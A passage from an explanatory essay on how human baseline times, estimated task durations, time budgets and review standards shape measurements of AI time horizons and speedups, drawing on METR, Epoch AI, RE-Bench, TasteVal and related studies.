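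This measure is unstable because its denominator, β − b, approaches zero as the AI's slope approaches the human slope, which sends the crossing point towards infinity. This partly explains why the measure doubled so much faster than METR's horizons. It also explains results like the one in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a horizon of about 840,000 years.

The proposal includes a test of how much the forecast would change with better human baselines. People with better incentives might persist more and succeed more often at long tasks, so the test kept the human curve's starting point but made success fall more slowly as tasks got longer.

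| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Forecast date for AI to beat people at every length |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's baseliners) | September 2026 |
| 50% | December 2026 |
| 80% | April 2027 |

The dates differ by only seven months, but this small gap depends on the forecast's assumption of hyperbolic growth, in which the AI's horizon reaches infinity on a particular date. Close to that date, the horizon grows so fast that even a much higher human standard delays the forecast only slightly. According to the post, the data on its measure support hyperbolic growth more than exponential growth, but this result depends heavily on which models are included.

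The crossing points are much more sensitive. If people succeeded at half of all 16-hour tasks, they would succeed at more than half of 2.3-hour tasks, where GPT-5's success rate is 50%. GPT-5's crossing point would then fall from 4.5 hours to below 2.3 hours. The proposal's author agrees, in the discussion of the 444-billion-minute result, that the horizons are "quite sensitive to the baselines".

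The crossing point is useful because an employer choosing between a person and an AI cares which is more likely to succeed. But it depends on the human failures that METR trusts least. Settling the matter would require paying a new group of baseliners in a way that rewards persistence on long tasks.

### Reanalyses of METR's human times

METR doesn't use the human success curve to calculate its 50% horizons, but the horizons depend on how it handles failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for those attempts in November 2026, these horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

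That increase is much smaller than the doubling in the invented example, where both people who failed had worked longer than anyone who succeeded. METR's pay scheme encouraged baseliners to give up early, and if many did, their failures would have less effect.

The correction barely changes the growth rate. Even if it raised the oldest AI's horizon by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, the ratio between them would grow by only 15%, or a fifth of a doubling. That is small compared with the many doublings on METR's chart, and it fits the small changes in doubling time that ErnestScribbler found.

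A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's baseliners would not have to be unusual to produce such an error. By METR's estimate of the spread, about one person in six takes more than 2.2 times as long as the typical baseliner, and another one in six is more than 2.2 times as fast.

Random error in the human times matters less for the overall uncertainty. Including it widened the confidence intervals for METR's time horizons by 14%. Those intervals were already wide, mainly because METR has few tasks at each length and the tasks vary a lot in how difficult they are for AI.

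ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners took on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. There is good reason to suspect they did, because METR tries to match people to tasks that suit them, and its pay scheme encouraged people to leave tasks they found too difficult. The people who succeeded at the longest tasks may therefore have been unusually fast, while a much more ordinary group set the times for the short tasks. Correcting for failures on each task separately would not fully remove this bias.

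METR's March note looked at an error in the opposite direction, the tendency of the longest recorded times to be too long by chance. To estimate the effect, the note added more random error to the human times, recalculated the horizons 200 times at each level of error, and measured how much they rose. Extending that trend backwards gives an estimate of the horizons without random error.

For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The result is very uncertain, since adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A simpler check, capping all human times at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

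For the strongest AIs, the corrections for failures and for random error might nearly cancel. METR roughly estimates that correcting for random error would lower the horizon by 30%. Correcting for failures would raise it by 28 to 47%, so applying both would leave it between 10% lower and 3% higher than the published one. Both corrections are too uncertain for this to confirm METR's figures, but applying only one would probably move the horizons too far.

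### How human time converts into difficulty for AI

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If this assumption were wrong, even perfectly measured human times would give misleading horizons. Nguyen and Fithian tested it in October 2026 by replacing log t in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others. All 26 AIs share one curve, so it shows how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general.

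The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the AIs' results on those families. Their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy.

The new curve substantially changed the two-to-15-minute horizons of six AIs, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and moved some outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the finding mainly changes estimates of past AI progress and has little effect on current horizons.

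Nguyen and Fithian take METR's human times as given and don't explain why the curve flattens. The way METR times people might be part of the reason. METR reviewed recordings and found that, on short tasks, baseliners spent much of their time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer. If some tasks have longer instructions, they take people longer without being much harder for an AI.

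Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The growth on METR's chart therefore reflects a real improvement in how well AIs do on these tasks, even if the minutes and hours on its axis are inaccurate. But people usually read the chart as showing that AI can now do a certain number of hours of human work, and that reading requires the minutes and hours to be accurate.

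The conversion could also change for tasks longer than METR's longest, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the curve should stay straight beyond that point.

### "Against the METR graph"

Some critics think the human baselines are too weak to support the conclusions people draw from METR's chart. *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's essay in the AI publication Transformer, objects to how researchers, engineers and businesspeople use the chart. Witkin writes that they share it to suggest AI is improving so fast that it may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

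One defence of the chart is that other benchmarks show similar growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks, with doubling times of two to six months. If METR's baseliners had distorted the trend, one might expect benchmarks with different human times to show a different trend.

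Witkin replies, also in Transformer, that these benchmarks are not independent checks. Many of their human times are guesses by the tasks' annotators. The benchmarks also share METR's problems with unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. Several benchmarks could therefore agree because they have the same errors.

Other benchmarks are limited evidence that METR's human times are right, because their human times could be wrong in the same way. If annotators everywhere guessed half the true time, all the horizons would be half as long as they should be, and comparing them would not reveal it. But halving every human time would leave the doubling time unchanged. Growth would look faster than it is only if human times were overestimated by a larger factor for longer tasks, with similar errors in mathematics, science and software.

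METR gives much the same answer in its January note. It says that the growth rate was always the most important result, and that what mattered most about its rules for human times was applying them consistently. Adding random error to the times had little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published ten months after Witkin's essay, supports METR on this point.

Witkin's argument about replacing workers is stronger. Claims about replacement depend on how long the horizons are and whether METR's baseliners resemble the workers in question, and neither can be determined from the growth rate. METR's own research also gives some support to the concern about guessed human times. SWE-bench Verified, whose human times are annotators' estimates, gave a shorter doubling time than METR's own tasks, and Kwa and colleagues suspect the annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks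 take.

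## Human times that were estimated instead of measured

Evaluators most need human times for long tasks, because strong AI systems already complete most of the short ones. Long tasks are also the most expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost over a million dollars. That assumes every attempt succeeds. If half failed after the full 32 hours, getting two successes per task would take about 6,400 hours. Even with two successes per task, the average time would typically be off by a factor of about 1.7, because METR's baseliners differ so much.

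When nobody succeeds at a task, METR uses a rough estimate of the human time, as ErnestScribbler points out. This problem has grown as METR has added longer tasks. The tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and revised the human time estimates for 26 tasks.

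Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times than shorter ones do, which is one reason not to take the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The 95% confidence interval for that horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and errors in the guesses add to that uncertainty.

An expert's estimate is only somewhat less accurate than a single timed attempt, according to figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If experts' errors were independent and as often too high as too low, averaging two estimates would be slightly more accurate than timing one person, and far cheaper. But averaging doesn't help if the experts all make the same mistake, such as forgetting to count the time people lose installing software. It therefore matters most whether estimates are consistently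 too high or too low, and whether that bias is the same for short and long tasks.

For tasks of a month or more, it isn't clear what an expert should estimate. Cotra notes that most projects of that size consist of shorter pieces that several people can do at once. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Suppose one person would finish a project in 160 working hours, a team in 40, and an AI in ten. The AI is 16 times as fast as the person but four times as fast as the team.

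### Estimates checked against a clock

*APEX-Agents*, a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor, directly compares estimated times with measured ones. It contains 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The professionals who wrote the tasks estimated how long an industry professional would need for each. The average estimate was 1.82 hours, ranging from 1.36 hours for banking to 2.40 for law.

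*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) checked its time estimates by having other experts do 96 of its tasks from scratch. These experts had neither written nor reviewed the tasks they were given. They took 1.37 hours on average, while the task writers had estimated 1.70 hours for the same tasks, which is 24% too high. The paper gives the error as 33%, but that figure compares the 1.37 hours with the 1.82-hour estimate for the whole benchmark, which includes 384 tasks that nobody timed.

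An AI that took ten minutes per task would be 10.2 times as fast as people based on the estimated times and 8.2 times as fast based on the measured times. This difference is small compared with the effect of choosing a contractor over a maintainer. The estimates might be further off for someone who had worked on the project behind the task, since that person would probably be faster than the experts who did it from scratch. The check also provides little evidence about tasks of 20 or 30 hours.

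The annotators' estimates in SWE-bench Verified seem to have the opposite error. Kwa and colleagues suspect it is largest for the easiest fixes. One likely reason is that the annotators assumed an engineer who already knew the code. Leaving out the time needed to learn it distorts short tasks much more than long ones.

Suppose a contractor needs 30 minutes to find their way around the code before starting any fix. A fix that annotators label as ten minutes then takes the contractor 40 minutes, so the label is 75% too short. A fix labeled as four hours takes four and a half hours, so the label is only 11% too short. If an AI's horizon grew in a year from 40 minutes to four and a half hours of contractor time, its horizon based on the labels would grow from ten minutes to four hours. The true doubling time would be 133 days, but the doubling time calculated from the labels would be 80 days.

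These numbers are invented, but a similar error probably helps explain the 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench. The annotators underestimated human times, and because they underestimated the short tasks most, AI progress looked faster than it was.

### Using a language model as the judge

Asking a language model how long work would have taken is cheaper still, and it works for jobs that nobody set up as a test. In February 2026 Amy Deng of METR published an exploratory study of 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Seven of METR's technical staff had produced them during their normal work in January. The method has five steps:

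1. GPT-4o shortens each transcript by summarizing what the agent did, but keeps the changes to the code.
2. GPT-5 reads the shortened transcript and works out which of the user's requests succeeded. If the user says thanks or moves on without complaint, the request counts as a success. If the user asks the agent to try again or to undo its work, it counts as a failure.
3. GPT-5 estimates how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed, without AI, to produce the successful output.
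4. The time the person actually spent is the number of ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the person was using several agents.
5. Dividing the estimated time by the time spent gives a "time savings factor" for each person and day.

If someone typed messages in 12 windows, or two hours, and GPT-5 estimated the work at eight hours, the factor would be 4x.

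The instructions in step 3 exclude a lot of work that an engineer without AI would never have done. GPT-5 had to assign zero minutes to failed requests, abandoned plans and agent setup. It also had to ignore trivial bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed, and explanations of code the agent had just written. Without these exclusions, an agent that made and fixed many mistakes would have appeared to save more time than one that got everything right the first time.

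The time in step 4 is also approximate. If someone reads an agent's code for 25 minutes without typing, most of that time may not be counted, which makes the factor too high. A one-word reply counts as ten minutes, which makes the factor too low.

#### What the validation covers

Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issues. GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones on average, though some were further off. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two sets was 0.83, so either set accounts for about 69% of the variation in the other.

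This check compares estimates with other estimates, because nobody timed the work being done by hand. Staff who had just watched an agent do a job may have misjudged how long it would have taken them, and GPT-5's estimates could match theirs and still be wrong. A correlation also cannot show whether all the estimates are too high or too low by the same factor. If GPT-5 doubled all of its estimates, the correlation would still be 0.83, but every time savings factor would double.

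GPT-5 seems to overestimate human times. Its estimates were longer than the staff's in most of the 34 cases. Deng suggests several reasons, including that GPT-5 tends to count a task as successful when the user simply leaves. It also evaluates each transcript separately, so it can count work that the user later had to redo.

Deng's time savings factor follows earlier work by Anthropic that estimated productivity gains from Claude conversations. According to METR, Anthropic's test on software tickets, in which teams describe pieces of work, found correlations between estimated and actual times of 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.67 for people. Claude's estimates accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in actual times, and people's for about 45%. METR's correlation of 0.83 for GPT-5 does not show that GPT-5 estimates human time better than people do, because the tasks were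 different and GPT-5 was given the finished code.

#### Why 13x is a soft upper bound

The time savings factors for the seven employees ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. Deng calls each person's factor a "soft upper bound" on their real productivity gain and believes the real gains are substantially lower.

One reason is that people do extra work when AI makes it easy, and much of it is worth less than its estimated hours suggest. In the eight code changes that one employee reviewed, about 47% of the estimated time was for work they would not have done without AI. Another reason is that METR's employees specialize, so they would often have been faster than the experienced engineer whose time GPT-5 was asked to estimate.

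People also use Claude Code for only part of the day. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4x and four hours in meetings that AI does not shorten. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5x.

The coding factor is only an approximate upper bound on a person's overall speedup because the study leaves out other uses of AI, and someone could gain even more from a chatbot when writing or reading. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the staff in the study. When several of them estimated their own daily speedups, all their answers were below the study's central estimates, and most were below the 90% confidence intervals. Those answers are also guesses, but they suggest that the method's errors are mostly overestimates.

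The employee with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Running several agents may have saved this employee a lot of time, or the employee may have taken on more low-value work. The study can't distinguish these explanations. It is best suited to telling a speedup of 1x from one of 10x or 100x, and Deng recommends using it that way.

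### From transcripts to finished code

In 2026, Epoch AI adapted the method to people whose transcripts it did not have. It studied 7,524 merged pull requests (accepted code changes) in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the code would need to make each change by hand. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates and spread it evenly over the days the contributor had worked on the change.

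It then counted the days on which 41 core contributors produced more than one person could have done by hand.

| Quarter | Days with contributions | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

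The 24-hour threshold is a clever choice because nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day. If the estimates are right, unusually hard work can't explain the days above it. The rise from 2.0% to 8.2% is less informative than it looks, since 2.0% of 101 days is only two days. The increase from about 1% in late 2025 to 8.2% is based on more data.

The share of days above 24 hours is sensitive to the models' estimates, however. The three models ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but the highest estimate for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimates were all half the true times, the share in the latest quarter would be 25.1%, because a day estimated at 12 hours would really represent 24. If they were all twice the true times, only days estimated at 48 hours or more would count.

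Epoch AI tested how stable the models' estimates were by asking for new estimates of 20 changes. More reasoning moved the median estimate by about 10%, and adding access to all the code typically made no further difference. The estimates were therefore stable, but they could still be wrong. Epoch AI notes that METR's validation does not apply to these estimates, because METR's judge read whole transcripts instead of finished code.

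Dividing the hours among days adds another error. If an engineer works on something for a week but records all the changes on Friday, the engineer's output on Friday will look superhuman. Epoch AI has no independent record of when people worked, so it can't measure how often this happens.

Epoch AI also treats its result as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI, engineers would build less or build it differently. The models estimated how long a person would need to make the exact change the engineer merged, so if agents write more code than a person would for the same feature, the estimated human time increases. This could explain part of the trend as well as raise the estimates overall, since engineers may have let agents write more of their code over the period.

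### Models' guesses about people and about themselves

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mostly tests whether agents can predict and control their own running time. In a preliminary study, it also found that models' time estimates depended on whose time they were asked about. Anthropic's Fable 5 estimated about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long.

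These answers imply speedups of 4x and 3x, but both the human times and the AI times are Sol's estimates. Across the benchmark's 222 tasks, Sol's estimates of its own running time were typically about three times the actual time. If its estimates for professionals were accurate and its estimates for itself were three times too long, the 3x speedup would really be about 9x. If both were three times too long, it would still be 3x. The study did not time professionals, so it cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

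The models were much better at saying how long a finished job had taken them, but largely because they could find clock readings in the transcript. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed these readings, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4. Most of that error came from short science questions, and on the other tasks the typical error was a factor of about 1.7. A model can't rely on clock readings to estimate how long a person would have taken, because none exist for work the person never did.

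### METR's 27 hours and OpenAI's two to four

METR's latest time horizons depend more on estimated times than its early ones did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. If the estimates at that length are double the true times, the 27-hour horizon is really 13.5 hours.

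The update also compares AI with people in ways that depend less on estimated hours. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. METR's staff judge the results of some open-ended work, and they found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though Newsroom America reports that newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

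OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest a much shorter time horizon than METR's 27 hours. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this implies a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, where extrapolations of METR's horizons based on a general index of AI capability are 33 times as long as the horizon Naam derives from OpenAI's data.

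Part of the gap could arise if OpenAI's two to four hours refers to a researcher who already knows the project, since that person will need less time than METR's low-context baseliners. In METR's test on its own code, contractors took roughly 70 minutes plus twice the maintainer's time. By that very rough rule, two to four hours for an insider would be about five to nine hours for a contractor, which would reduce an elevenfold gap to between four- and fivefold. Most of the gap must have another cause, and Naam's explanation, that real research is messier than benchmark tasks, is plausible.

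The improvement between March and October also depends on the labels. OpenAI's researchers may have forgotten how long things take by hand, and by October they might have labeled a task as two hours that they would have labeled as one hour in March. But for this to explain the whole improvement, on the same assumption about how success falls with length, the March tasks would have to take people nearly three times as long as the October tasks with the same label. A change in the kind of work could also explain some of the improvement, since OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

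### How estimates can create or hide acceleration

An error that grows with task length does not necessarily make progress look as if it is accelerating. Suppose the recorded human time R depends on the true time t like this:

R = k × t^a

The constant k makes all times too long or too short by the same factor. The exponent a determines whether the error grows with task length. If a is above 1, the recorded times become increasingly too long as tasks get longer, and a horizon that doubles every D months appears to double every D/a months, which is too fast but still a constant rate.

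Errors in human times make steady progress look like acceleration only if they start growing partway up the range of task lengths. This can happen at the point where evaluators stop timing people and start estimating. In the following invented example, the true horizon doubles every six months, and evaluators measure tasks of up to four hours correctly but estimate the longer ones.

| Month | True horizon | Recorded horizon if estimates drift upwards (a = 1.5) | Recorded horizon if estimates drift downwards (a = 2/3) |
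|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| 6 | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h |
| 12 | 8 h | 11.3 h | 6.3 h |
| 18 | 16 h | 32 h | 10.1 h |
| 24 | 32 h | 90.5 h | 16 h |

In the third column, the doubling time appears to fall from six months to four as soon as the AI reaches the estimated tasks. In the fourth, it appears to rise to nine months. The downward drift could also hide a real acceleration. If the true doubling time fell from six months to four at that point, the chart would still show six months.

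A constant error in the estimates matters much less. If METR's estimates for long tasks were all 24% too high, like those in *APEX-Agents*, measured horizons would gain about an extra third of a doubling as they moved from timed to estimated tasks. After that, they would grow at the true rate again. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would be about a month ahead of the true horizons.

It is hard to know how much estimates drift in practice. The closest figures come from *AgentTime*, where Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the same kind of exponent to agents' forecasts of their own running times. They got 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for GPT-6 Astra. If estimates of human time behaved similarly, a true doubling time of six months would appear to be between 5.4 and 6.7 months. These drifts are mild but go in different directions, so switching judges partway up the scale of task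 lengths could itself change the trend's slope.

Small changes in METR's trend are therefore hard to interpret. If estimated times grew as true times raised to the power 1.11, a steady four-month doubling time would look like 3.6 months. Between eight and 27 hours, the estimates would have to drift by only 14%, far less than anyone could detect with the few timings available for long tasks.

Larger changes are harder to attribute to bad estimates. Cotra describes horizons as doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If horizons had doubled every six months from about one hour in March 2025, they would have reached ten hours by November 2026. For estimation error to explain the rest of the increase to 27 hours, METR's human times at that length would have to be 2.7 times too long on average. That is much more than the 24% error in *APEX-Agents*, although those tasks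 were far shorter. Progress has probably been faster than the long-run trend, even if some of the apparent acceleration comes from the estimates.

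## Time limits, permitted tools and what counts as finished work

Even an accurately measured human time depends on the conditions of the test. Evaluators decide how long people and AI may work, whether people may use AI themselves, and how good the result has to be. Changing one of these conditions can change whether the AI or the people win, even when the participants stay the same.

### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

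Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR showed this in 2024 with RE-Bench, which has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor (GPU). The tasks are open-ended and the score rises as the solution improves, so METR could compare human experts with AI agents at several time budgets.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
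| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agents |

An AI company could have advertised the first row and a sceptic could have cited the last, and both would have been right.

These are ratios of scores, so the first row doesn't mean that AI was four times as fast. A speedup would compare how long people and agents took to reach the same score, and it would vary with the score chosen. The agents reached low scores much sooner than the experts did, but they never reached the experts' 32-hour score within the same budget, so there is no speedup to report at that score.

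Each human attempt lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour result in the last row is the best of several attempts rather than one continuous effort. The agents also divided their time among separate runs. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview about the results, leading models of the time performed between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts over eight hours. Keeping the best of several runs improved the models' standing considerably, but not to the level of the top experts.

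### Why people overtook the agents

In a July note, METR (2026) explains the crossing with a model of apple picking. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach and then run out, while people pick more slowly but can reach more of the tree. The model would also explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, since the second run mostly finds the same improvements as the first.

Suppose an agent finds one improvement to a program every half hour, up to a total of six. A person spends an hour reading the code and then finds one improvement per hour. After two hours the agent leads by four to one. After eight hours the person leads by seven to six, and after 32 hours by 31 to six. But if four people each work for eight hours and only the best result counts, the human score stays at about seven. RE-Bench's 32-hour human result combines eight-hour attempts in this way, so it may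 understate what one expert could do with four working days.

Current AI agents also tend to do better with one long run than with several short ones. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of work on the software and systems that run AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks. It compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total GPU time. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons. On the benchmark's "operator" tasks, however, the best of four short runs scored slightly higher on average. Time limits also affect comparisons between AI models. On three of the benchmark's tasks, the model leading halfway through the budget did not finish first.

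### Whether people still overtake AI

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones. METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

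GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress on the problem, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. Across all its runs, METR estimated horizons of between zero and $3,000. Since $3,000 would pay for 20 hours of human work, people with a larger budget would still have beaten the agents.

The human cost in this calculation is very uncertain. If an agent's gains have levelled off at 1.2%, its expenditure horizon is what people would charge for a 1.2% improvement. Doubling the estimated human cost would double the horizon without making the agent any better.

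On some newer tests, people no longer catch up with AI models when both get a larger budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with human experts on eight AI research tasks, with up to 40 hours on one GPU for each attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's score in less than half the GPU time, an advantage of between 2.0x and 2.4x at every budget from ten to 40 GPU-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that a larger budget would put the experts ahead.

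Newer models are probably part of the reason. Opus 4.8, one of the stronger models in METR's NanoGPT test, was also slightly behind the experts in *TasteVal*, at 0.84x. The problems also differ, because people had already optimized NanoGPT heavily before METR's agents started, while Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and made progress quick to check.

### What changes when people can use AI

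RE-Bench allowed its human participants to use AI tools, while METR prohibited these tools for most of its other baseliners. If a task takes a person eight hours without AI and four hours with AI, an agent that finishes it in one hour working alone is eight times as fast as the unaided person and four times as fast as the person with AI.

The unaided time is the right baseline for measuring how much human labour the work used to require. The assisted time is better for a company whose staff already use AI and that is considering giving the job to an agent. But an assisted baseline goes out of date quickly. If next year's tools let the person finish in two hours and the agent takes 45 minutes, the agent's speedup falls from 4x to 2.7x, although both have become faster. Evaluators who let people use AI therefore need to report which model those people used.

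#### The same coder for people and models

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to compare judgement about experiments without also comparing programming skill, so they gave every participant, human or AI, the same coding agent, based on Opus 4.8. The participant described an experiment, the agent ran it and reported the numbers, and the participant decided what to try next. Human participants could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

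This design removes one of AI's main advantages, since the experts no longer have to write code by hand. Other choices also made the human baseline stronger. The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent four to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted, while the models' results were averages over six runs. Comparing the models with an average expert would therefore have made Opus 5.5 look even better.

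How far ahead Opus 5.5 is depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Opus 5.5 compared with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPU time to reach the same score | 2.3x as efficient |
| Final score with the full budget | 1.14x as high |
| Average cost per run | $282, compared with $9,123 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 1.15x to 4.37x. The trend also depends on the measure used. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

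Counting only GPU time also leaves out some of the time it takes to learn an unfamiliar system. An automated monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' proposed experiments per run, mostly because the descriptions left out necessary details, but only 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, but the hours spent rewriting them would have made the experts look slower if Jaffe and Sherburn had measured elapsed time.

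A clear score may have helped the models. On versions of four tasks that hid how they were scored, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, which would put it behind the experts. The drop was not statistically significant. The 0.54x is also a lower bound, because the experts could see the scores when they did the tasks. Real research often lacks a clear score, so the models' advantage may well be smaller there.

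#### People who direct an AI, and the same AI alone

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) allowed people to use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The seven tasks involve building an AI agent for a business, for example to review invoices. The builder has to question a simulated customer to find out what the business needs. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and the study compared them with three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 on its own.

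Because the same model is on both sides, the comparison shows what a person adds to it. The answer depends on which human attempt one uses:

| Human score | Tasks where people led | Tasks where AI led |
|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two attempts | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3 |
| Higher of the two attempts | 6 | 1 |

The first row also has one tie. With two people per task, the results are weak evidence about applied scientists in general, but they show how much the best-attempt rule in *TasteVal* could matter. People were better at questioning the customer, obtaining 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model.

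The study can't show how much AI speeds up the work compared with unaided people, because everyone in the human group had access to AI.

### Passing the tests and being ready to use

Many benchmarks count a task as finished when the code passes automated tests. Maintainers of real projects also care whether the change is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break other code.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs) from SWE-bench Verified, written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers did not know who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the reviews.

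Maintainers also reject good human work. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and the reviewers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI's approval rates by 68%. Without this adjustment, a model with 34% of its changes approved would seem to meet the standard about a third of the time, even though its changes were approved half as often as the accepted human work.

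Requiring a maintainer to approve the change, instead of only requiring it to pass the tests, cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from about 50 minutes to about eight. Both calculations used the same human times. These horizons are imprecise because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that relying on the tests alone substantially overstates the horizon.

METR doesn't take this as proof that the models can't meet the maintainers' standard. The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems.

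Human and AI times should cover work finished to the same standard. If a baseliner can stop as soon as the code passes the tests, the recorded time leaves out the tidying that a maintainer would require. If the human time covers a finished change but the AI's time covers only a draft that passes the tests, the comparison overstates the speedup.

### Adding review and repair to the AI's time

A draft that needs more work can still save time, as long as the evaluator counts that work:

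speedup = H / (M + R + F)

H, M and R are the human, model and review times, as in the *GDPval* formula. F is the time a person spends fixing the draft, whereas the *GDPval* formula assumes that the person redoes a failed draft from scratch.

METR (2025) roughly estimated F in an August update on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its changes by hand and found none ready to merge. The four that passed the tests would have needed about 26 more minutes of human work on average, mostly for missing tests, documentation and formatting.

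Those 26 minutes of repair limit the speedup to 3x, even if the agent works instantly and nobody has to review the code. If the agent takes ten minutes and the review another ten, the whole process takes 46 minutes, a speedup of 1.7x. Dividing 78 minutes by the agent's ten alone would give 7.8x. Across all 15 changes, including those that failed the tests, METR estimated an average repair time of 42 minutes, which would lower the speedup in this example to 1.3x.

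Nobody timed these repairs. The model is now old, and newer agents probably leave less to fix. The two projects have stricter standards than many companies need for a prototype or an internal tool, where a change that passes the tests may be good enough.

### Freelance projects

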